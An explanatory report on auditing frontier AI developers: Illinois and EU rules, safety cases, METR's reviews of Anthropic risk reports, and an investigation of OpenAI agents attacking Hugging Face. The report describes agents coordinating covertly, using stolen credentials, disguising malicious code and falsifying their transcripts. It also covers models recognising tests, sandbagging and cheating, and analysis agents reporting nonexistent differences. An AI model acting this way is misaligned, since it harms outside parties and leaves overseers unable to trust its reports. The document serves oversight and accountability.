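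Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that many auditors in the third round again declined to judge areas under investigation, including the protection of minors on TikTok. If auditors in Illinois did the same, a developer facing a lawsuit like California's case against OpenAI could receive an audit that left out the conduct at issue. The state's guidance could say that an investigation is not by itself a reason to withhold a conclusion.

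The third round also gives an early indication of how outside criteria affect audits. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online, and most companies now compare their practices with them. FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to verify ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had reached the same conclusion the year before, so the guidelines may not explain its firmness. It also found that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough, although AliExpress rated its fraud risk as "very low". A willing auditor can evidently challenge a company under imperfect criteria, but better criteria would make it harder for a less willing auditor to avoid judging whether the company's measures are adequate.

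OpenAI will soon go through this process because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT's search function will now be subject to risk assessments and independent audits, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

### "All liability and no standards"

Several industry groups opposed Illinois's audit requirement, arguing that nobody had settled the criteria. Adam Kovacevich, head of the trade group Chamber of Progress, said the requirement would expose sensitive systems to untested auditors in a regime that is "all liability and no standards", as quoted in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. TechNet, another trade group, objected to "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to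 WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*.

NetChoice (2026) made the most detailed version of this argument in testimony to legislators. It said an auditor cannot certify "meaningful human oversight" when nobody has specified what "meaningful" requires. The audit then "becomes theater", it argued, giving an appearance of accountability without a real ability to assess compliance.

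According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. That addresses who will carry out the audits, but not what they will measure. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives a better reply, which is that auditors will mostly check whether developers keep their own published commitments, so they do not need an agreed definition of a safe model. Developers and auditors also have until 2028 to prepare.

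This reply works only for specific commitments. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights acknowledges that several developers still make vague commitments, and NetChoice is right that an audit of these could become theatre. NetChoice's criticism also applies to the terms "substantially complied" and "internal controls". It applies less well to another of its examples, "no unreasonable risk", which is not a standard in the enacted law.

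The complaint about liability is also only partly right, because an unfavourable audit does not automatically lead to a fine. The attorney general would have to sue and prove a violation. Still, Cooley warns that the findings could become evidence in such a case, and a developer can't easily prepare for an undefined standard.

Even where the objection is correct, the state could write the missing standards instead of dropping the audit. Trade groups that dislike regulation might not welcome that either.

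### Who should set the criteria

The best argument for letting developers set their own criteria is that they usually know most about their models. They can add a test as soon as they discover a new danger, while a regulator may take a year to consult on it. Companies can also try different methods and copy the ones that work. This argument is strongest for new risks that experts still disagree about.

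The argument for state-set criteria is that a company should not choose the standards it is judged by. A common minimum would catch Developer A in the example above and let readers compare companies. It suits subjects where good practice is reasonably settled, such as keeping test records or restricting access to model weights. The danger is that officials who know less than the developers will choose a poor test, and companies will then concentrate on passing it.

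Manheim and colleagues think fixed standards can be worse than useless, partly because organisations keep producing inconsistent versions. They proposed a permanent board to keep standards up to date. They point out that a safety standard written for ChatGPT at its release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. By then its developer had replaced the underlying model and added image handling, and outsiders had built programs that used such models to carry out multi-step plans, a use the original testers had not anticipated.

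The proposed board would revise auditing methods as well as criteria. The proposal compares it to the bodies that set accounting standards and to regulators of medicines and nuclear power. The board would have auditors examine how a company develops a model, including its data, management and safety culture, because some dangers can't be seen in the finished product. Drug inspectors similarly check how a factory makes a drug as well as testing the pills.

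The case for a board rests mainly on these comparisons, which are mixed. The US accounting board corrected its expensive first standard for auditing internal controls, but this took three years, which would be far too slow for AI. Because so many of the relevant experts work for AI developers, a board could also come to favour the companies it sets standards for, a danger that Manheim and colleagues recognise from the regulation of medicines.

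These approaches can work together. A statute could set out the lasting duties, while a board could set minimum thresholds, specify the tests, review both at least once a year, and issue urgent changes between reviews. Developers could add stricter commitments, which auditors would report on separately. California's proposed state-set baseline for the auditors it designates could become the minimum in such a system.

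A board would be less suited to deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but how much of that risk to accept in return for the model's benefits is a political choice. Legislators could set the limit themselves or give the decision to an official who answers to them. Auditors would then report whether the evidence shows that a developer has stayed within that limit.

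## How to write a safety report that can be checked

Vague promises leave an auditor with little to check. Regulators could help by setting clearer criteria, but developers can also make their reports much easier to check by writing them differently.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model will not help an untrained person make a nerve agent." Evidence is what someone has observed, such as test results or records of how people used the model. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. A report might state that a model is safe and then list twelve test results, without explaining which results would have led to the opposite conclusion.

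A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has long required safety cases from the operators of offshore oil platforms. The writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can inspect. A safety case applies only to its stated use, so one written for a model that only the company's staff can use, under constant monitoring, would not cover the same model after a public release.

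Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment, in which AI models pursue goals their developers did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Four smaller claims support it, covering Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests.

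Each of the four supports only a weaker conclusion, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both fail only when the model realises it is being tested, the second check adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. Anthropic lists this awareness as a limitation of its argument, and the numbered claims help readers work out which conclusions it would weaken.

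### Rewriting a vague sentence

Safety reports often contain sentences like this invented one: "We tested the model extensively and have appropriate safeguards against biological misuse." An auditor could hardly find it false, because almost any amount of testing could count as extensive. The table rewrites the sentence one detail at a time.

| Detail added | New wording | What could contradict it |
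|---|---|---|
| Test | "Ten outside biologists each spent 40 hours trying to get usable instructions for 50 restricted laboratory tasks." | Contracts, time records and transcripts |
| Threshold | "They succeeded on two tasks. We had decided beforehand not to release the model if they succeeded on more than three." | A second expert's grading of the transcripts, or a limit dated after the test |
| Model version and date | "They tested version 4.1, with the safeguards we released it with, from 1 to 12 March 2027." | Logs showing a different version or weaker safeguards at release |
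| Person responsible | "Our head of biosecurity reviewed the results and approved the release on 19 March." | The approval record, or an interview with that person |
| Conditions for lapsing | "This conclusion lapses on 19 September 2027, or earlier if we retrain the model, loosen its safeguards or learn of a method that defeats them." | A later change with no new test |

When the developer set its limit matters as much as the numbers, because a developer that has already seen the results could set the limit just above them. If the report also states the conditions under which its conclusion lapses, an auditor can check months later whether the conclusion still holds, when the developer may have changed the model several times.

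A reader still can't tell from the new version whether the model is safe, because even two successes may be too many, or the biologists may have missed an obvious approach. The developer also needs to justify its limit, perhaps by arguing that no three tasks on the list would be enough to make a weapon. A specialist could then examine the list and dispute the argument.

### The Nimrod safety case

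On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably leaked and ignited on a very hot air duct. The danger came from design decisions made about 15 to 40 years earlier.

The aircraft had a recent safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had worked on it between 2001 and 2005 with a Ministry of Defence team, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

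Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems presented the work as complete when it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and it did not tell the ministry how many. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports, which made the safety case look more reliable than it was.

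Defenders of safety cases reply that people failed to do the work, which is little evidence against the method. Haddon-Cave largely agreed, and the review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York who helped develop a widely used notation for safety arguments, had already warned in 2008 that some safety cases were written to excuse existing designs and then left on a shelf.

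In a 2011 paper, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that people who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and recommended asking them to look for ways it could be unsafe. The Nimrod crash supports this criticism, since the people analyzing the aircraft's safety had assumed it was safe before they began. But a single crash can't show how often safety cases lead engineers to find and fix a hazard.

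Haddon-Cave's reforms partly met Leveson's objection. The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong, and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. They should also be "home-grown", meaning that the people who run the system write them rather than outsiders. The review also called for a military airworthiness regulator independent of the people who buy and fly the aircraft, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

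An AI developer could apply the same ideas by having the staff who test its models write the safety report. The report could also state at the front how many risks remain open and who accepted each one. If BAE Systems had put its open hazards on the first page, the ministry would have found it much harder to accept the work as finished.

### What the EU and Illinois require

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the market. In some cases they can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The table compares the Model Report with the transparency report a large developer must publish under the law the Illinois General Assembly passed.

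| Subject | EU Model Report | Illinois transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its design, training, capabilities, expected uses and intended behaviour | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions |
| Reasons for release | A detailed justification that the risk is acceptable, the safety margin, and how the company decided | None |
| When those reasons lapse | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | None |
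| Tests | Methods, results and uncertainties, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results |
| Safeguards | A description of each and its limitations | A summary of other steps taken under the developer's framework |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, or reasons for not using any | The extent of their involvement |
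| Updates | When something materially undermines the justification, and at least every six months for a company's most capable models | With each new or substantially modified model |

The EU's Model Report is close to a safety case because the company has to argue that the risk is acceptable and explain what would change that conclusion. In Illinois, a developer could report that testers got dangerous help in 40% of attempts without explaining why it released the model anyway. The EU report's other strength is its random samples. A company can pick flattering examples, but random ones give the AI Office some chance of noticing if the software often graded answers wrongly.

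The Illinois Act has the advantage of letting the public read the report. It also requires summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", so researchers could use software to compare results across developers. But the Act doesn't set a common format. If one developer reports a success rate per attempt and another reports it per tester, the software will compare figures that mean different things.

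A legislature can require developers to give different information to different readers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give details of planned training runs only to governments, but share information about risks, near misses and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers. Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap, because a description of a new safety technique may also reveal how a company builds its models.

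### Reporting how a test was done

A test result is hard to interpret without details of the test. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 60% on questions about handling viruses. That would be alarming if experts scored 40%, but much less so if students with a search engine scored 70%. The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. A model that scores 60% with one attempt per question might score 80% with several attempts and access to scientific papers. If the testers left the safeguards switched on, a low score might mean the model refused to answer questions it could have answered correctly.

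STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to bring out such details. It initially covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template. Developers would explain:

- which danger the test relates to, and what result would be worrying
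- how they wrote and graded the questions
- which version they tested, and what they did to get its best performance
- the model's results, with their uncertainty
- how people performed on the same test
- how the results affected the developer's conclusions.

Complete reporting would let a reader see, for example, that a reassuring score came from a test with no human comparison. But it does not improve a poor test, and outsiders still have to trust the developer to include tests with unfavourable results. An auditor can check for omissions by comparing the published results with the developer's full record of the tests it ran.

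### Producing facts and analysing evidence

Outsiders can contribute new facts or examine what the existing facts show. Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls these "fact generation" and "evidence analysis" and thinks people conflate them too often. For example, an outsider who tries to break into a company's computers generates a fact about its security. Using the results and everything else the company has disclosed to judge whether thieves could steal a model is evidence analysis.

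METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies dangerous AI capabilities, both produces facts and analyses evidence. In March 2026, for example, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates* page. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly analyse evidence.

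Shlegeris suspects that outsiders should produce only a small share of the facts in a risk assessment, and companies should report the rest. Producing facts and reviewing a company's claims may need very different skills, so it isn't obvious that one organisation should do both. But METR's experience suggests some benefit from combining them. Its own tests had caught an Anthropic model cheating, which gave it reason to doubt Anthropic's favourable account of the model's character.

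The annual audit in Illinois will consist mainly of analysis, and even excellent analysis can reach a false conclusion if the facts are wrong. The auditor must describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed. It would also help readers if the auditor noted whether they had established each important fact themselves, checked it against records, or accepted it from the developer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

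The reviews began in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For many of its questions, METR had to assume that Anthropic had answered in good faith.

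METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the next such report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages it had removed from the public version, along with a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR rated the main claims on how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence, how well the reasoning supported each claim, and whether METR agreed.

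METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not have hidden bad goals from the company's tests, because the model might have recognised many of the tests as artificial. METR traced this doubt through the rest of the argument and found that it weakened Anthropic's case on three of the report's eight routes to disaster, including the poisoning of later models' training data.

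METR also learned things that were missing from the report. Anthropic told it privately that an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out suspicious tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought it more likely that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic should state more clearly what a model would need to be able to do to carry out sabotage, ideally in a form that tests could disprove. Even after the revision, METR found too few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

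The most revealing dispute was over a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, and used the answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and its earlier review show what that sentence left out. Three employees had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. The lowest probability the other 15 could choose was "less than 50%", so they could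 all have thought there was a 49% chance and still been counted as not believing it. METR added that the survey's title and wording might have nudged staff towards low estimates, and that contacting only the employees with worrying answers could have added pressure.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer, and to add that the software improvements in the question were "modest". It recommended surveying more people and letting them give any percentage. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but its most important criticism was that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the model automating dangerous research.

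METR reviewed two parts of the August report in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report and was, by its own description, relatively lightweight. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) was based on much wider access to internal data. In that review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

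Readers could check little of the reasoning behind that judgement. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the redacted details could help other developers speed up. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its word.

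### A report that names no company

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed AI agents inside four companies, including unreleased models, and found that the agents were doing significant engineering work there. METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for assessing misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. A model can cause harm inside a company before it is released, so a report tied to the release would come too late.

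METR chose not to attribute its report's findings to particular companies. Shlegeris describes the report as deliberately very hard to use for comparing developers. He explains that comparisons put pressure on the worst company to improve, but they also give companies more to lose by sharing private information. Leaving out names makes sense if the aim is to inform people about the overall level of risk.

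When a report anonymises its findings, a customer or regulator who reads about a serious weakness can't tell which company has it, and a careful company gets no credit. A compulsory audit can't be anonymised, because a particular developer has to answer for each finding. A state could still publish an anonymised report on the whole industry alongside the audits. Starting in 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a similar annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents.

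### Fixed templates and free argument

A fixed template lets readers see at once what a developer has left out, makes reports easier to compare, and gives a new auditor somewhere to start. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on business accounting to design a template for AI systems in general. Kim and colleagues combined it with interview questions and a rubric of good practice, then tried the process on a tool that labels business documents and one that allocates housing assistance. The trials and six expert interviews gave early signs that the process was usable in different organisations and could find problems specific to each system. Neither system resembles a frontier model, and Kim and colleagues concluded that future versions would need more flexibility.

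Templates go out of date. A form written in 2023 would probably have had no box for whether a model can tell when it is being tested. Staff may also come to treat a completed form as proof of safety, much as happened with the Nimrod. A developer that writes its own argument instead can focus on a particular model's greatest dangers, but it can also dwell on its strongest evidence and skim over the weakest.

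A safety report should use a template for model versions, dates, test conditions, results and open risks, because developers rarely have a good reason to report these differently. Developers should be free to structure their case for accepting the remaining risk, provided they number their claims and state what would overturn each one. Reviewers can then ask the same questions about each claim, as METR did with Anthropic's major claims.

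## What the auditor can see and how sure it can be

A safety report can be precise but false, and auditors can check whether it is true only by using evidence the company holds. The more of that evidence they see, the more claims they can check and the more confident they can be in their conclusions.

### What each kind of access can show

Suppose a developer says that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, that the released model had the safeguards it described, and that bad results would have delayed the release. Each claim needs different evidence.

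| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an outsider can get dangerous help from it today | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Versions without safeguards, and the model's internal workings | What the model could do if its safeguards failed, and whether it may be underperforming on purpose | Whether the company runs other, riskier models |
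| Training and testing records | Which version staff tested and when, and whether the company left out bad results | Anything nobody recorded |
| Records of computing use | Whether the company carried out a large training run it did not mention | What the resulting model can do |
| Governance records, such as minutes and approvals | Who approved the release, and which results they had received | Whether they had already decided informally |
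| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice, and which records to ask for | Anything staff do not know or are afraid to say |

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine everything inside the model, and grey-box access is somewhere in between.

An auditor can be right about one system and still mislead readers about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. For example, a company's public chatbot may be well guarded while a version built for one customer has weaker safeguards. Or the chatbot may be secure while the company stores the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards. The paper therefore recommends auditing the company as a whole. An auditor could begin by asking for a list of every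 model the company runs and checking it against records of computing use.

Auditors also need enough time to use their access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four working days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its assessment. A voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 working days are often necessary.

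### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors have two standard ways to tell readers how thoroughly they looked. One is limited assurance, as in a review of quarterly accounts. The accountant mainly questions managers and looks for figures that do not make sense. The accountant then gives a deliberately weak conclusion, that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

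A full annual audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, meaning a high level of confidence. The auditor tests individual records, confirms balances with banks and examines the company's controls, then states an opinion that the accounts are fair. This opinion is not a guarantee, because auditors check samples and fraudsters can forge documents.

The same distinction applies to AI audits. "We saw no sign that the developer skipped a required test" is a much weaker conclusion than "the developer ran every required test", although a hurried reader may confuse the two.

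### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which extend this idea to frontier developers. At the lower levels, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate deception.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to one system, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents |
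| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, practice that differs from policy |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
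| AAL-4, very high | Permanent; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say an AAL-1 audit cannot detect a gap between a company's documents and what its staff do. The Illinois audit is meant largely to find such gaps, so it would need to reach something like AAL-2.

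One very uncertain estimate is that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would cost a developer at the Illinois revenue threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has measured how often an audit at each level catches a planted error. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from a larger market. Still, an auditor who uses the levels has to state what they accepted without checking.

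The top two levels were not feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026, partly because the auditor would have to be confident that nothing important was missing. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick, or turn off a safeguard with a small change to the software, and leave few traces. Rewards for whistleblowers might help. Compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's chips were used for so that a hidden training run would show up as unexplained use, might also help, but it is technically difficult to do well.

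Another obstacle is secrecy, because the records that would convince a sceptical auditor are often the ones a competitor or foreign government would most like to steal. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution. They let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but they still need too much computation for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried protected hardware that keeps each side's material private, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

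The auditor would also need to know that the system had not changed since the last check. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

### How many cases to check

At AAL-2, an auditor relies heavily on samples. Suppose a developer requires a second person to approve any request to switch off a safeguard for a customer, and staff skip this step in 2% of cases. If the auditor checks *n* randomly chosen cases, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^*n*, because each case has a 98% chance of being in order.

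| Cases checked | Chance of finding at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 25 | 40% |
| 60 | 70% |
| 149 | 95% |

An auditor who checks 25 cases will therefore miss the problem more often than not. The calculation assumes that there are many cases and the auditor picks them at random. If the company picks them, even 149 clean cases may show only that the company chose clean ones.

Sampling is a poor method for rare and important events. Suppose a developer makes four major releases in a year and skips a required test before one of them. An auditor who examines one release at random has a 25% chance of finding the omission. Because major releases are few and important, the auditor should examine them all.

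Even four clean releases in a row would be weak evidence that the next one will be clean. A release process that failed one time in five would still produce such a run about 41% of the time (0.8^4). The auditor therefore also needs to study how the process works, for example whether an executive in a hurry could overrule the person responsible for the test.

### Why test results may not predict behaviour in use

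An auditor can confirm every number in a test report and still not know how the model will behave once people are using it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much about a model's behaviour beyond the test's specific settings. In use, a model may have different instructions, more tools and much longer tasks. Real attackers far outnumber the testers and may be more persistent. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in use, and repeating the test will not fix this.

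Testing is harder still when many AI agents work together. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate. Testing one agent alone could not have revealed what hundreds would do together.

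Test results are still among the best evidence available. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue goals beyond the task. But an auditor should, where possible, compare test results with records of real use.

### When a conclusion expires

An accurate conclusion about safety can become outdated. Suppose an auditor concludes in March that a model's safeguards block almost all requests for help with a weapon. In April the developer connects the model to new tools and loosens a filter that annoyed customers. The model is the same, but the March conclusion no longer describes the system people are using.

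Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each conclusion should lapse when the model, its safeguards or the type of release changes materially. Developers change their systems constantly, so no audit would stay valid for long if every small change cancelled its conclusions. Experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

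Conclusions about past compliance stay true longer. If a developer ran its promised tests in February, that will still be true in December. Much of the Illinois audit will consist of such conclusions, which provide little information about the models the company is running when the audit report comes out.

A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. Major releases, large training runs and serious incidents need their own reviews soon afterwards, while records are complete and people remember what they did. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI agents' misbehaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

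Settings that change daily need continuous checks. Software could compare the live system with the version the auditor examined and send an alert when a filter or a tool changes. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models had carried out the hack. An annual audit could not have shortened that delay, but continuous monitoring might have if someone had read the alerts and had the power to act on them.

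### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation that followed shows that outsiders can learn a lot from a short visit but still have to take a lot on trust. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days between late July and mid-August 2026.

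In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out to explain what the agents did and why. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, including the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another one. They also did not judge OpenAI against any criteria, so their work was an investigation rather than an audit.

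They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for data. At first they received about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in. That search could have missed agents that took part in other ways. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some overlapping with the first set, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

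The researchers then tested whether this larger collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it because some sections were missing. An auditor could check other records the same way, for example by picking model releases at random and asking for the matching approvals.

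Most transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, the agent under review had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

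GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The researchers noticed no instance of it lying in its analysis, but said they might have missed one. Using another developer's model for the analysis would have reduced this risk, although OpenAI might not have wanted to send its records to a competitor's system.

Wijk and colleagues reported several other limits:

- They could not question the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
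- Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases the researchers found were obvious, but more ambitious tampering might have left no trace.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report.

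They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their wording and redactions.

The visit was shorter than even an AAL-1 audit would normally be. Yet it produced a detailed account of the agents' behaviour that outsiders could not have put together from public information, and the completeness test gives readers a specific reason to trust the data. The account of individual agents' motives is less certain, because so much of it passed through unreliable software. The assessment also does not confirm OpenAI's version of events. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, but the researchers did not see that report before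 publication or check its claims.

### Whether staff feel free to talk

The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI employees, who helped them understand how the company had put the data together. Interviews like these can lead an auditor to tests that nobody wrote up or objections that were left out of the minutes, but only if staff believe they can answer honestly.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation and that Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the incident.

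Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* compares the three's differing accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told Balesni that the issue was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, and denies leaking any. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

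OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described but gave no details.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI suspected the dismissed researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an app the company had not approved for this purpose. OpenAI said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni said the investigators had named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt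 denies giving confidential information to reporters, and the public evidence does not show who is right.

The dismissals could make other employees less candid, whichever side is right. Staff who cannot tell whether their colleagues were fired for misconduct or for talking to METR have a reason to say less to the next outsider. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, and OpenAI says it forgives good-faith mistakes and encourages debate about safety. But an auditor who hears no complaints in an interview will find it harder to tell whether employees have no concerns or are afraid to raise them.

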